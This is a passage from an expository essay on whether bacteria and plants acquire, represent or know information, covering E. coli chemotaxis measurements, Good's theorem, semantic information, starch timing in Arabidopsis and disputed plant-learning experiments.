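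To measure the actual rate, Mattingly and colleagues fixed cells to glass in a channel where they could change the concentration of an attractant in about a tenth of a second. Fluorescent labels inside the cells showed how active CheA was. For 442 cells, they raised the concentration by 10% ten times and lowered it by 10% ten times, and recorded the response. For another 262, they held the concentration constant and recorded how much CheA's activity fluctuated. They also tracked freely swimming cells to work out what changes in concentration a cell would meet in a gradient. They calculated the information rate from the response, the noise and the typical signal. Finally, they filmed cells climbing four gradients, in which the concentration rose by about 10% to 50% per millimetre.

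In the shallowest gradient the cells acquired about 0.002 bits per second, and in the steepest about 0.035. Even at the higher rate, a cell needs nearly half a minute to acquire one bit, and by then it has tumbled many times. A cell would need about one bit per second to establish before each tumble whether the concentration was rising or falling. A yes-or-no signal that carries a hundredth of a bit is right about 56% of the time. Yet the cells climbed at 2% to 8% of their swimming speed, which was 66% of the maximum possible with the information they had.

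So E. coli uses most of the information it has, and a cell with no other limits would need more information to climb a gradient much faster. This is good evidence for the modest version of Worley's third step, that accuracy is useful. But it is also evidence against the strong version, because E. coli still reaches its food when it can barely tell whether it is moving up or down the gradient.

For nearly fifty years, most biophysicists thought that physics prevented the cell from getting more information. Molecules reach the receptors by diffusion and arrive irregularly, so even a cell that counted them perfectly would measure a short-lived concentration imprecisely. In 1977 Howard Berg and Edward Purcell calculated this limit and argued that bacteria come close to it.

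Mattingly, Kamino and colleagues (2025), in *Chemotaxing E. coli do not count single molecules*, tested the idea by comparing two estimates a perfect observer could make of how fast the concentration is changing, one from every molecule that arrives at the receptors and the other from CheA's activity alone. They repeated the single-cell measurements with the amino acid aspartate at three background concentrations. At the middle one, by their figures, about 120,000 molecules per second reach the cell's cluster of receptors. In shallow gradients, CheA's activity carried at most about 1.4% of the relevant information in those arrivals. In the steepest gradient the share rose to about 10%, but only because a perfect observer had little more to learn from the arrivals. Cells vary, and they estimated that the best 5% might come five times closer to the limit than a typical cell but still fall well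 short of it.

According to Mattingly and colleagues, a cell only has to judge the direction correctly slightly more often than it gets it wrong, because its progress adds up over many runs. They say Berg and Purcell went wrong by assuming that the cell has to be right on each run.

By the square-root rule, a hundredfold gap in information means roughly a tenfold gap in speed. Endres says an ideal cell has a few-fold advantage in the simulations. He finds the study compelling but wants more detailed simulations of the cell's chemistry, since the result relies mainly on formulas from information theory. He also mentions earlier work suggesting that bacteria may not need more information. Antonio Celani and Massimo Vergassola, for example, argued that E. coli behaves like a generalist, maximizing the food it gets in the worst case across all possible distributions of food.

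Mattingly and colleagues list several possible reasons for the gap. The same cluster of receptors has to work across a very wide range of concentrations and for many different chemicals. Packing receptors together amplifies weak signals but probably adds noise. Better sensing might also be possible but take more resources than it is worth. They suggest looking for individual cells that come close to the physical limit. If such cells exist, the machinery is capable of better sensing, and the resources it would take or competing demands prevent it in the other cells.

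### Why free information cannot hurt

The usefulness of information has a proof, at least for an ideal agent. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good considered someone who has to choose among several acts and can first make an observation at no cost. Suppose that P(e) is the probability of getting result e, and that EU(a|e) is the expected utility of act a given that result. Good showed that

Σₑ P(e) maxₐ EU(a|e) ≥ maxₐ Σₑ P(e) EU(a|e)

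The left side is the agent's expected success if it looks first and then picks the best act given the result. The right side is its expected success if it picks the best single act without looking. The left side cannot be smaller, because an agent that has looked can still do what it would have done without looking. It is larger whenever some possible result would make a different act better.

The proof assumes that the observation is free and that making it does not alter the situation or the value of the acts. It also assumes that the agent updates its beliefs by conditionalization, which means that its new probability for any state of the world equals its old probability for that state given the result. The agent must then choose the act with the highest expected utility. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls the conclusion clearly false when stated without such conditions.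 For example, reading the last page of a detective novel first provides free information but spoils the book.

Good also assumed that the agent becomes certain of what it has observed, which no bacterium could be. Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, proved the same result without this assumption. His proof covers evidence that only makes some possibilities more likely, such as a glimpse of a cloth by candlelight that leaves its colour in doubt. It assumes that the agent updates by a rule that the philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed for such cases.

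The theorem is about expected success, so good evidence can still lead to a bad outcome on a particular day. It also doesn't establish how much a piece of information is worth, or whether it justifies the resources needed to get it.

### What a cue is worth

We can answer both questions with a simple model of a population of cells. Suppose that in each generation either food X or food Y arrives, with equal probability, and that every cell has to prepare for one of them beforehand. Cells that prepared for the right food divide in two, and the others die.

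If a share f of the cells prepares for X, the population multiplies by 2f when X comes and by 2(1 − f) when Y comes. Its long-run growth, in doublings per generation, is

G = ½ log₂ 2f + ½ log₂ 2(1 − f)

The best choice is f = ½. Half the cells then die in every generation and the other half double, so the population stays the same size. If 70% of the cells prepare for X, the population shrinks by about 8% per generation in the long run. If all the cells prepare for X, the population dies out the first time Y comes.

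Now suppose that all the cells receive the same chemical cue, which indicates the right food 80% of the time. The best policy is for 80% of them to prepare for the food it indicates and 20% for the other. Growth is then

0.8 log₂ 1.6 + 0.2 log₂ 0.4 ≈ 0.278

doublings per generation, or about 21%. This is exactly the information that the cue carries. Without it, there is one bit of uncertainty about the food. With it, 0.722 bits remain, and the difference is 0.278 bits. A perfect cue carries one bit and lets the whole population double every time. The engineer John Kelly found the same equality in 1956 for a gambler who receives unreliable tips and bets at fair odds.

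Good's theorem applies only if the cells use the cue correctly. If 99% of them follow it instead of 80%, the occasional wrong cue kills almost the whole population. In the long run, the population shrinks by about a fifth per generation, which is worse than if the cells had ignored the cue.

The exact match between growth and information also depends on the harsh conditions and on all the cells sharing one cue. If unprepared cells survived without dividing, the same cue would add only about 0.215 doublings per generation. If conditions stayed harsh but each cell had its own independent cue, 80% of the cells would be right in every generation, and growth would be 0.678 doublings per generation, more than the information in any one cue. A shared cue adds less growth because its errors affect all the cells at once.

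So far we have assumed that reading the cue doesn't slow growth. Suppose instead that the population can take several independent readings, each right 80% of the time, and that the materials and energy used for each reading reduce growth by 0.1 doublings per generation. After each set of readings, the cells split between the two foods in the best proportions.

| Readings | Growth before costs | Gain from the last reading | Growth after costs |
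|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 0.278 | 0.278 | 0.178 |
| 2 | 0.461 | 0.182 | 0.261 |
| 3 | 0.594 | 0.133 | 0.294 |
| 4 | 0.691 | 0.097 | 0.291 |
| 5 | 0.764 | 0.073 | 0.264 |

Each reading makes the cells' information about the food more accurate, but adds less than the one before. The fourth adds 0.097, but making it subtracts 0.1, so natural selection would favour cells that stop at three. If making each reading subtracted more than 0.278, selection would favour cells that make none.

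Real sensing always uses some energy. Acquiring a bit takes at least kT ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature, or about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, compare this with a hamburger that contains a million joules and is equally likely to be in either of two places. Without the one bit that gives its location, an eater with time to visit only one place would lose half a million joules on average. The physical minimum is therefore trivial, and the resources that matter to a cell are those it uses to build and run receptors and enzymes. Nobody has yet shown that these demands explain why E. coli senses so poorly, but the model shows that poor sensing need not be a defect.

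### Preparing for a sugar before it arrives

A cue is useful only to a cell that responds to it in the right way, and the cell need not have learned the response. As E. coli travels through the gut, it meets lactose first and then maltose. Mitchell and colleagues (2009), in *Adaptive prediction of environmental changes by microorganisms*, found that lactose switches on the genes for digesting lactose and, to some extent, those for digesting maltose, but maltose does not switch on the lactose genes. They also found that cells that had already met lactose did better when maltose arrived.

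Mitchell and colleagues compared this to Pavlov's experiments, in which dogs learned to salivate at a signal that regularly came before food. But the dogs learned the connection from experience, while a bacterium has the response even if it has never encountered either sugar. Natural selection acting on its ancestors built the connection between the sugars into how its genes are regulated.

The same experimenters also grew bacteria for several hundred generations on lactose that was never followed by maltose. These populations lost the early response. A dog that stops getting food after the signal gradually stops salivating, but an individual cell keeps preparing for maltose. Only its descendants change, as mutants that waste less on the preparation outgrow the rest.

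The cell's receptors and enzymes therefore carry the information that lactose is present now, while the lineage has acquired the information that maltose usually follows. Some authors call adaptation itself a form of knowledge. If they are right, the knowledge that maltose follows lactose belongs at least as much to the lineage as to the cell, since only the lineage can correct it.

### Information without knowledge

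Carrying information isn't enough for knowledge, or almost everything would know a great deal. In a counterexample from Alex Flint, a computer in a shipping container uses a camera to find an object and stores the object's position in its memory. The light that reaches the camera also strikes the computer's metal case, where it knocks electrons about and leaves microscopic traces. In principle these traces could carry as much information about the object's position as the memory does. But nothing in the container can read them, and it would be odd to say that the case knows where the object is.

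One could reply that the traces are too faint to count, because they are mixed up with the effects of everything else that has ever struck the case, and recovering the position would require knowing about all of that too. This reply may work for the case, but it doesn't work for another of Flint's examples, in *Knowledge is not just precipitation of action*. A simple go-kart drives straight until it hits a wall, turns a little, and carries on. Someone fits it with sensors and a hard drive that records everything they detect. The kart now carries more information about the track than a kart that looks ahead and plans its turns. That information is clear, but it has no effect on the driving.

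Flint therefore tried a definition based on action. If we froze the world just as a kart entered a right turn and replaced the turn with a left one, the clever kart would do worse than if it had approached a left turn from the start, because it would already have begun to turn right. The simple kart would do equally well either way, with or without the hard drive. On this proposal, a system has accumulated knowledge of its surroundings to the extent that such a sudden swap makes it perform worse.

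E. coli only just passes Flint's test, by accumulating a few seconds' worth of knowledge. When experimenters suddenly raise the concentration around a cell, CheA responds as if the cell had swum toward food, and a free cell would keep running in whatever direction it was facing. The effect wears off in about ten seconds, as the receptors adjust.

But Flint found a counterexample to this definition too. A ship's crew makes an accurate map of a coastline, and then the ship sinks before anyone uses the map. The map never guides an action, so swapping one coastline for another would not change what anyone does. Yet a visitor who watched the crew draw it would surely have said that they were gaining knowledge of the coast. Charlie Steiner, commenting on the essay, suggests that people count the map as knowledge because they expect maps in general to be readable by somebody. That seems right, but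 it makes the knowledge depend on people who may never read the map.

### Counting what matters for survival

Kolchinsky and Wolpert in effect reply to the computer case and the hard drive. They call carried information syntactic information. Semantic, or meaningful, information is the part of it that affects whether the system continues to exist. They identify this part by scrambling the links between the system and its environment, leaving both otherwise unchanged, and seeing how this affects the system's survival.

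In their first example, rocks are swapped among different fields. The rocks are no more likely to have crumbled to dust a year later, so whatever information they carried about their fields was worth almost nothing to them. A hurricane is more active, drawing its energy from the warm sea, but it lasts about as long if it is moved to another stretch of warm sea under cool air. But when birds that store food in a forest are moved at random to other forests, they cannot find their stores, and more of them die within the year.

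The same method can separate the useful bits from the rest. In one model, food is equally likely to be in any of five places in a row. A forager in the middle begins with perfect information about the food's location, which amounts to log₂ 5, or about 2.32 bits. But it can reach food in any of the three central places immediately, so distinguishing among them doesn't help it. Scrambling those distinctions doesn't change its chances of survival, but scrambling anything more lowers them. The remaining information, whether the food is at the left end, at the right end or in the middle, comes to about 1.37 bits. This is the forager's semantic information, the smallest amount that fully preserves its chances of survival.

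Unlike the forager and the birds, which have their information at the start, a bacterium acquires information as it swims. For such cases, Kolchinsky and Wolpert instead scramble the flow of information from the environment to the system. They measure this flow with transfer entropy, the same kind of quantity that Mattingly and colleagues measured in E. coli.

In *Semantic Information in MC* (2024), Brand, Wang and colleagues applied the method to a simulated bacterium that runs and tumbles on a grid of a hundred squares. It loses weight at every step, regains some when it lands on food, and dies when its weight reaches zero. It compares the number of food particles nearby with the number a step earlier, and normally it can count up to nine. They made it progressively less sensitive and ran the simulation 20,000 times for each version. Survival hardly changed as long as the bacterium could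 count to four, but fell markedly when it couldn't. When food was scarcest, though, survival rose roughly in step with the information that the moving bacteria acquired.

*Semantic information in a model of resource gathering agents* (Sowinski, Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues, 2023) found a similar threshold in a simulated forager that turns toward any food it detects. Adding errors to its sense of direction made little or no difference to how long it lived up to a critical level, but beyond that level, the forager's expected lifetime fell sharply. Extra accuracy can therefore be worthless even when getting it uses no resources. This is consistent with Good's theorem, which rules out harm from such information but doesn't guarantee a benefit. These results come from models, and *The Physics of Life* (2025) describes proposals for testing the idea in flow reactors and synthetic cells.

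The survival test handles the computer case and the go-kart's hard drive well. Scrambling the traces or the recordings would change nothing for the computer or the kart, so neither counts as meaningful. The test has more trouble with the map. Scrambling the map would have made no difference to the ship that sank, but Kolchinsky and Wolpert define their measure over a range of similar cases, and accurate charts save lives across a fleet that mostly comes home. Whether the lost map was meaningful therefore depends on which other ships are counted with it, and they leave that choice to the investigator.

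The test also separates a bacterium from a thermostat. Scrambling the link between E. coli and its food could kill it, whereas scrambling the link between a thermostat and the room's temperature would leave the room too hot or too cold but the thermostat would last as long as before. If information that a system needs to survive is knowledge, then E. coli knows whether its food is increasing, though very imprecisely and only for a few seconds at a time.

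There are two reasons to doubt that the measure captures knowledge. First, people know many things that don't affect how long they live, such as who won the battle of Waterloo, and survival is the wrong standard for those. Second, Kolchinsky and Wolpert count information as semantic whether it helps or harms the system's prospects. They imagine a mutant bacterium that senses where food is and swims away from it. Scrambling that information would help the bacterium live longer, so the information counts as semantic even though its value to the bacterium is negative.

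## Whether plants learn and represent

Plants, like bacteria, have no nerves but depend on information about their surroundings. Growth toward light is the most familiar example. Rosciglione (2026), in *Plant Behaviour, Adaptive Plasticity and Evolution*, explains that when light falls on one side of a stem, the hormone auxin builds up on the shaded side and the cells there grow longer. The stem bends toward the light until its two sides are evenly lit. The difference in auxin stands in for the direction of the light in the same limited sense that the angle of Watt's governor stands in for the speed of the engine. It reflects light that is falling on the stem or fell on it recently, and involves no prediction.

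Leaves do something more impressive at night, when they have to make their food last until a dawn that has not yet come.

### Dividing the starch by the hours left

Arabidopsis, a small weed widely used in plant research, stores part of the sugar it makes by day as starch and lives on it at night. If a leaf uses the starch too quickly, it starves before dawn and stops growing, and growth doesn't restart at once when sugar returns. If it uses the starch too slowly, it wastes food it could have used to grow. A leaf uses about 95% of its starch by dawn, at a nearly constant rate.

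If every day were the same, a fixed rate would be enough. Graf, Schlereth and colleagues (2010), in *Circadian control of carbohydrate availability for growth in Arabidopsis plants at night*, tested this by bringing on the night unexpectedly early. The leaves immediately began to use their starch more slowly, and it still lasted until the usual time of dawn. Scialdone, Mugford and colleagues (2013), in *Arabidopsis plants perform arithmetic division to prevent starvation at night*, proposed that the leaf in effect divides the starch it has by the time left until dawn:

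R = S/T

Here R is the rate of starch use, S is the amount of starch and T is the number of hours until the expected dawn. Suppose a leaf gains 5 units of starch per hour of normal light and dawn comes every 24 hours.

| When darkness begins | Starch in store | Hours to dawn | Units used per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours after dawn | 40 | 16 | 2.5 |
| 12 hours after dawn | 60 | 12 | 5 |
| 16 hours after dawn | 80 | 8 | 10 |
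| 12 hours after dawn, on a dim day | 30 | 12 | 2.5 |

A leaf that always used 5 units of starch an hour would run out eight hours before dawn after the early nightfall, and would have half its starch left at dawn after the late one.

Scialdone and colleagues tested all four conditions on plants raised with 12 hours of light and 12 of darkness, with five or six plants per group. In each condition, the starch fell at a nearly constant rate and was almost gone by dawn, though the rate differed between conditions. They got the same result for normal and early nights in a grass whose lineage split from that of Arabidopsis at least 140 million years ago.

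The line would be straight whether the leaf set its rate once, at dusk, or kept dividing its remaining starch by the hours left until dawn. Halfway through a normal night, it would have 30 units and six hours left, so the rate would still be 5 units an hour. To tell these two possibilities apart, Scialdone and colleagues interrupted the night with five hours of light, which brought the starch back to about its level at dusk. In the example, a leaf that kept dividing would then have 60 units and five hours left, so it would use 12 units an hour. The real plants used their starch significantly faster after the interruption than before it, so they do not set the rate only once, at dusk.

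Chemistry can do this kind of division without anything like a brain. Scialdone and colleagues suggest that the concentration of one molecule in the leaf follows the amount of starch, while that of another follows the time left until dawn. The starch molecule attaches to the starch grains and lets enzymes break them down, and the time molecule detaches it. The further away dawn is, the more of the time molecule there is, and the more slowly the starch breaks down. In another version they describe, the time molecule becomes more common as dawn approaches and helps break the starch down, so the leaf multiplies the amount of starch by 1/T. Both versions fit the measurements equally well.

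When Moraes, Mengin and colleagues (2022) reviewed the evidence in *The circadian clock mutant lhy cca1 elf3 paces starch mobilization to dawn*, nobody had identified either molecule. They also describe a rival theory in which the leaf keeps its sugar level steady. In this theory, signals about sugar adjust the leaf's circadian clock, a network of genes and proteins that completes a cycle about once every 24 hours, and the clock adjusts how the leaf makes and uses starch. It is therefore not certain that the leaf divides one quantity by another, but both theories require information about time from the clock.

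### When the clock is wrong

Plants with a faulty clock provide the best evidence that the leaf uses an estimate of when dawn will come. One mutant's clock runs fast, and on ordinary 24-hour days the plant runs out of starch about 21 hours after dawn. With 60 units of starch at dusk, it uses about 6.7 units an hour instead of 5, as if dawn were nine hours away instead of 12. When Scialdone and colleagues started the night early, the mutant used its starch more slowly, as a normal plant would, and again ran out about 21 hours after dawn, so it seems to divide its starch correctly but by the wrong number of hours.

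Healthy plants make a similar mistake if experimenters change the length of the day. Moraes and colleagues report that plants raised on cycles of 17 or 28 hours still pace their starch to run out about 24 hours after the last dawn. If half of a 28-hour cycle is dark, the starch runs out four hours before dawn. On a 17-hour cycle, the division rule implies that nearly half the starch is left when the lights come on. Outside a laboratory, dawns are almost exactly 24 hours apart in every season, so pacing starch to last 24 hours from the last dawn works very well, and the plant does not need to measure the length of the night.

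The timing largely survives the loss of important clock genes. Moraes and colleagues studied a mutant that lacks three of them, and in which the daily rhythms of the remaining clock genes are weak and badly timed. They measured how fast its starch fell under five combinations of day length and brightness, and estimated when the starch would run out. The estimates ranged from 23.5 to 25.8 hours after dawn, compared with 23.7 to 25.2 in normal plants. The mutant also used its starch more slowly after an unexpectedly early dusk, though not quite slowly enough. The information about time may therefore come from several parts of the clock together, or from a partly independent timer that nobody has found.

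Whatever the mechanism, this is a clear case of misrepresentation. Some state of the leaf has the function of indicating how far away dawn is. On a 28-hour day it is wrong, so the plant starves for part of the night. The thermostat with a lamp under it was wrong only by a standard people had set, whereas natural selection gave the plant's clock its function, and the plant is harmed when the clock fails. The leaf's state also stands in for something absent, which the governor's arms could not do.

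The plant does less well on flexibility and revision. Its clock also helps time photosynthesis, growth and flowering, so the same information has several uses, but natural selection built in each of them. Light resets the clock, but a plant raised on 28-hour days still expects dawn too early every night.

### Whether the clock amounts to belief

If the plant's clock can be wrong about when dawn will come, the plant may seem to have a belief about it. The philosopher Morgan (2018) argues in *Pictures, Plants, and Propositions* that many current theories imply this.

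A belief is a propositional attitude, a mental state directed at something that can be true or false, such as the claim that dawn is six hours away. Many philosophers used to think that only creatures with sophisticated concepts could have such attitudes. In recent decades mainstream theories have loosened their standards, largely because it seems obvious that a dog can believe there is food in its bowl. Morgan objects that the circadian clocks of plants, and other systems that appear to have no mind, also meet these looser standards.

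His target includes what he calls tracking theories. A simple one holds that a state represents a condition if its function is to vary with that condition so that the rest of the system can act accordingly. On this theory, a certain state of a rat's brain represents food behind a door because it normally occurs when food is there, it sends the rat to the door, and evolution or learning put it in place for that reason. The starch timer has the same features. It normally varies with the hours left until dawn and sets the rate of starch use, and natural selection preserved it because it does so. So if these features are enough for the rat to have a belief, the plant has one too.

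One can read this as a case for plant belief. A defender of plants would say that we should apply our best theories consistently, and that reluctance to do so is only a prejudice in favour of creatures with brains. Worley could welcome this conclusion, since it would mean that plants have true beliefs about the world. McCarthy had already ascribed three beliefs to a thermostat, so he would probably have found it less surprising than most people would.

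But the argument works equally well in reverse. Someone who is more confident that plants have no beliefs than that any of these theories is correct can conclude that the theories leave something out. The obvious candidate is the way beliefs combine with other beliefs and with desires. A woman who believes that dawn is six hours away can use that belief to decide whether to go to bed, to work out when a ship will arrive, or to conclude that the glow in the east must be a fire. The possible uses can't all be listed, because they depend on whatever else she believes and wants. In the plant, the corresponding state feeds into a fixed set of processes.

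It is hard to decide how much combining to require. If a belief must be available for any purpose, many animals will not count as having beliefs, and perhaps some people won't either, since people often fail to apply in one setting what they know in another. A low requirement might imply that the plant has beliefs, because its estimate of the time combines with a measure of its starch. It may be better to accept that this is a matter of degree, and that representing something takes much less than believing it. The plant's clock represents the time until dawn, which is a substantial result even though it doesn't require a belief.

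Even the claim about representation has a gap, because experiments on the starch timer show fairly precisely what it represents, but the physical thing that does the representing is still unknown. Bechtel, in *Representing Time of Day in Circadian Clocks*, distinguishes these as the content and the vehicle of a representation. In most human cases the vehicle is easier to find than the content. For example, a biologist can point to the ink on a page without being able to read the language.

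### Adaptation as knowledge

The plant's rule that dawn comes 24 hours after the last one is correct, and no plant learned it. Some writers would call the rule itself knowledge, along with every other feature that fits an organism to its surroundings.

The psychologist Henry Plotkin held in the 1990s that the thick stem of a cactus, which stores water, is a form of knowledge that water is scarce where the cactus lives. The philosopher Karl Popper said in a 1989 lecture that trees may know they can find water by pushing their roots deeper, and that flowering plants know warm days are coming. Both developed an idea from the zoologist Konrad Lorenz, who had argued in 1941 that a horse's hoof suits the steppe before the horse is born, and that our basic ways of perceiving the world likewise suit it before we have any experience. Lorenz thought that species had acquired these features from the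 experience of earlier generations.

This idea has some merit. The shape of the stem carries information about rainfall, since plants with such stems mostly live in dry places. Lineages also acquire this information through something like trial and error, as variants that suit the conditions leave more offspring and the others die out. Popper thought science worked in much the same way, with theories in place of organisms.

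The usual reply is that the dryness of the desert explains why cacti have thick stems, but no cactus believes that the desert is dry. The dryness shaped the lineage, and each plant inherited the result. Similarly, a key fits a lock because a locksmith measured the lock, but only the locksmith knew its shape. The reply is even stronger for the cactus, because nobody designed its stem and so nobody had to know that the desert was dry.

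The reply seems right about the stem. If a gardener moves the cactus to a rainforest, the stem may rot, but the plant has not misrepresented the weather, because no part of it uses the stem to predict rainfall. The 24-hour rule is a harder case, because a process in the leaf uses it every night to set how fast the leaf breaks down starch. If the rule is false, the rate will be wrong. An inherited feature can therefore be part of a representation if something in the organism uses it in this way.

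But one thing we value in knowledge is that the knower can give it up when it is false, and a plant cannot give up even the 24-hour rule. Only its lineage could, as with the bacteria that prepare for maltose. If we call this knowledge, the word covers every successful adaptation, including the hoof and the cactus stem, and no longer distinguishes an organism that has found something out from one that was born suited to its surroundings. Whether any plant has found something out is a question about learning.

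### Peas that followed the wind

In associative learning, an individual comes to treat one event as a sign of another, as Pavlov's dogs did. Biologists have found it in many kinds of animal. *Learning by Association in Plants* (Gagliano, Vyazovskiy and colleagues, 2016) reported the first strong evidence for it in a plant.

Pea seedlings were grown in the dark, each at the bottom of a Y-shaped tube. Three times a day for three days, a small fan blew down one arm for 90 minutes. An hour after the fan started, a blue light came on for an hour, always in the same arm as the fan for some seedlings and always in the opposite arm for others. The light switched between the left and right arms, so only the fan's position indicated where it would appear. On the fourth day, when the seedlings were about to reach the fork, 26 of them received the fan alone, placed so that it predicted light in the arm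 opposite the one where they had last received it. Another 19 seedlings received neither fan nor light.

All 19 seedlings tested without the fan grew into the arm where the light had last been. Among those tested with the fan, 62% of the seedlings trained with light beside it grew into the fan's arm, and 69% of those trained with light opposite it grew into the other arm. Gagliano and colleagues concluded that the peas had learned what the fan indicated about the light, and that this learning had overridden their usual tendency to grow toward light. In a second experiment, with 83 seedlings, most of those trained and tested during their normal daytime again grew into the arm the fan indicated, but those trained and tested at other times did not.

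The percentages correspond to 17 of the 26 seedlings. The difference between 17 in 26 and none in 19 is far too large to be chance, so the fan certainly seems to have had an effect. But it may only have disturbed the seedlings' growth so that they grew into either arm at random. If so, about half would have grown as predicted anyway, and there would be about an 8% chance of 17 or more doing so. The first experiment is therefore better evidence that the fan interfered with growth toward the light than that the seedlings understood it as a signal.

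Markel (2020), in *Lack of evidence for associative learning in pea plants*, repeated the experiment with more plants, and the person recording where each plant grew did not know how it had been treated. Markel also tested whether a fan alone attracts, repels or confuses the seedlings. He found no sign of learning. Among seedlings exposed to the fan and light together, the 61 with the fan on the last day did not differ significantly in where they grew from the 60 without it (p = 0.335). The same was true of seedlings exposed to the fan and light in opposite arms, 42 with the fan on the last day and 40 without it (p = 0.387).

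However, Markel's undisturbed seedlings showed only a slight preference for the arm where the light had last been, whereas all of Gagliano's had grown into it. In a comment on the replication, Gagliano and her colleagues argued that this made the test worthless. Pavlov's experiment would not have worked with dogs that did not salivate at food, and a fan can't become a sign of light to plants that barely respond to light. They suspected that light had leaked between Markel's tubes, which stood close together in a small cabinet.

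Markel replied that the perfect preference is the result that needs explaining. Most experiments on growth toward light use several hours of light from one side. These seedlings received one hour, mostly from above, after earlier hours of light from the opposite direction, and Arabidopsis seedlings have barely begun to bend after an hour. He accepted that his closer spacing let in more stray light, but after comparing pictures of the two experiments, he argued that the cameras caused most of the apparent difference in brightness.

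Markel's experiment was a weak test of learning because its light was a poor reward. Gagliano's result, however, depends on 19 undisturbed seedlings behaving with a regularity that Markel could not reproduce. A convincing new experiment would first need conditions in which the light works reliably in more than one laboratory. It would then need many seedlings, blind scoring, and a control group for which the fan and light had come on equally often but independently. If the fan steered only the seedlings for which it had predicted light, and steered them clearly more than half the time, it would be hard to deny that they had learned.

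### Mimosas that seemed to count

*Mimosa pudica* is a small plant that folds its leaves when touched and also moves them in a daily rhythm. Vishton and Bartosh (2025), in *Can Mimosa pudica Plants Enumerate Light Exposure Events?*, kept mimosas in a dark tent, gave them 12 hours of light on each of two days and none on the third, and repeated this pattern for 74 days. A camera took a picture every 20 seconds, and they measured movement by how much the pictures changed.

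The researchers were mainly interested in the six hours before the lights were due to come on, when the tent was always dark. Averaged over the whole period, the plants moved about 6% less in those hours before a dark day than before a light one. This difference was absent at first, appeared after about 15 days and then grew more slowly, roughly like a learning curve.

The plants might have been following a 72-hour rhythm instead of counting, so Vishton and Bartosh shortened each "day" to 20 hours, and then changed its length at random, between 10 and 32 hours, after every three-day pattern. They report that the plants adapted to the 20-hour days at once, and that in the random phase the pattern held for days of 12 to 24 hours. They suggest that a plant can keep track of whether it has had one or two periods of light, as long as the periods are neither too short nor too far apart.

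The evidence for this is weaker than it sounds. On the 20-hour days, the plants again moved less on average before a dark day, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.415), and the test used only six repetitions of the pattern. Vishton and Bartosh acknowledge that they noticed the limits of 12 and 24 hours only after looking at the results. They also treated all the plants, which grew in 18 cups and often touched one another, as one group. They argue that one group is enough for a first demonstration, since one talking pig would prove that pigs can talk. But a 6% difference in movement is harder to interpret than a talking pig, because it has many possible causes.

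Two days of light in a row might leave a mimosa less active without any counting. Vishton and Bartosh reply that such an effect should have been there from the start. However, the plants were growing throughout the experiment, and a larger plant might react differently to the same amount of light. The study had no control group that could separate growth from learning. The most useful control group would be mimosas given the same number of light and dark days in a random order. Those plants would have no pattern to learn, so if they also came to move less after two light days, anticipation would not explain the effect. It would also help to measure each plant separately and retest the 12- and 24-hour limits. Vishton and Bartosh say that they haven't proved that plants count and ask others to repeat the work.

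### Tomatoes, drought and ultrasound

Farkas, Király and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term transcriptional memory and association-forming ability of tomato plants*, looked for learning in gene activity instead of movement. They exposed tomato plants to five minutes of ultrasound, to a solution that imitates drought by making water hard to absorb, or to both together. Some plants received one of the treatments again five or ten days later. The study used 168 plants, three for each measurement.

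Farkas and colleagues chose four genes, two that had responded to drought but not to ultrasound, and two that had responded to ultrasound but not to drought. One of the drought genes makes a water channel. In plants that had experienced drought and ultrasound together, ultrasound alone five days later made this gene more active, as drought would have done. The researchers found a similar effect in three of the four genes and took it as a sign that the plants had associated the two treatments. When they repeated the treatment after ten days instead of five, the effect was gone.

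This would be useful to a tomato if ultrasound regularly came before drought, but the plants experienced the two together only once. The reported comparison also leaves out tomatoes that had experienced drought alone before hearing ultrasound five days later. If those plants responded too, the earlier stress would have made them more sensitive in general. The experiment shows an association only if the response depends on the pairing. For two of the genes, Farkas and colleagues rely on finding no significant difference between the responses to ultrasound and to drought, but with only three plants in each group, even quite large differences can fail to reach significance. A stronger study would include the missing comparison, use many more plants, and check whether the supposed warning helps tomatoes survive a real drought.

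None of the three studies yet shows that a plant can learn that one event predicts another. The starch experiments are much more secure, because several groups have found the same pattern under many conditions. But these experiments reveal the inherited part of the plant's behaviour.

### The dispute over plant cognition

The debate about whether plants have minds is much older than the experiments on training peas. In *Plant cognition after Darwin*, Pecere (2026) describes how the naturalist Alexander von Humboldt considered in 1793 whether plants can feel, and decided that the question was purely subjective because there was no sure way to settle it. In 1880 Charles Darwin and his son Francis compared the tip of a root to the brain of a simple animal, because it seems to receive impressions and direct the movements of the parts behind it, though they noted that plants have no nerves. Pecere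 finds that the two sides still rely on much the same considerations. Those who attribute minds to plants point to the continuity between living things, while their opponents warn against seeing ourselves in plants.

In 2018 the philosopher Fred Adams argued that neither plants nor bacteria have cognition. In his view they respond inflexibly to what is happening here and now, whereas a thinking creature has states that mean something and can be false. Miguel Segundo-Ortin and Paco Calvo replied the following year that plants anticipate events, make decisions, remember and learn, and that cognitive scientists no longer all agree that cognition requires representations.

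The starch timer counts against part of Adams's argument. A leaf that saves starch for a dawn 16 hours away is responding to more than its present conditions, and the state that controls the saving can be false in at least a minimal sense. Adams's argument about flexibility is stronger, because the leaf cannot adjust to a 28-hour day. Segundo-Ortin and Calvo have good evidence for anticipation but much weaker evidence for learning, since the pea experiment was among the most important evidence for it.

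In a 2021 paper whose title begins "Debunking a myth", the biologist Jon Mallatt and his colleagues argued that plants are not conscious, that their electrical signals do not integrate information as a nervous system does, and that nobody has shown them to behave proactively instead of just following stimuli. They added that even if peas were capable of associative learning, this would not prove that they are conscious, because such learning can happen without consciousness. That seems correct, but if a plant could learn without being conscious, it might also know something without being conscious. Showing that knowledge requires consciousness would need a separate argument.

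The dispute over plant cognition makes little progress partly because the two sides can disagree about what cognition requires. The philosopher Jonny Lee has discussed the objection that plants cannot be cognitive because cognition works on representations whose meaning does not depend on an outside interpreter. Defenders can answer by looking for such representations in plants or by adopting a theory on which cognition does not need them. If they do the latter, no experiment will settle the dispute, because both sides can agree about everything the plant does and still disagree about whether to call it cognition.

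Rosciglione tries to avoid this by saying in advance what she would accept. She denies that plants have animal-like minds, but allows them a minimal kind of cognition, without consciousness or representation, if they meet four conditions. They must combine several signals according to the context, choose flexibly among responses, use information beyond the immediate stimulus, and adjust as whole organisms in ways that a simple link between stimulus and response cannot explain.

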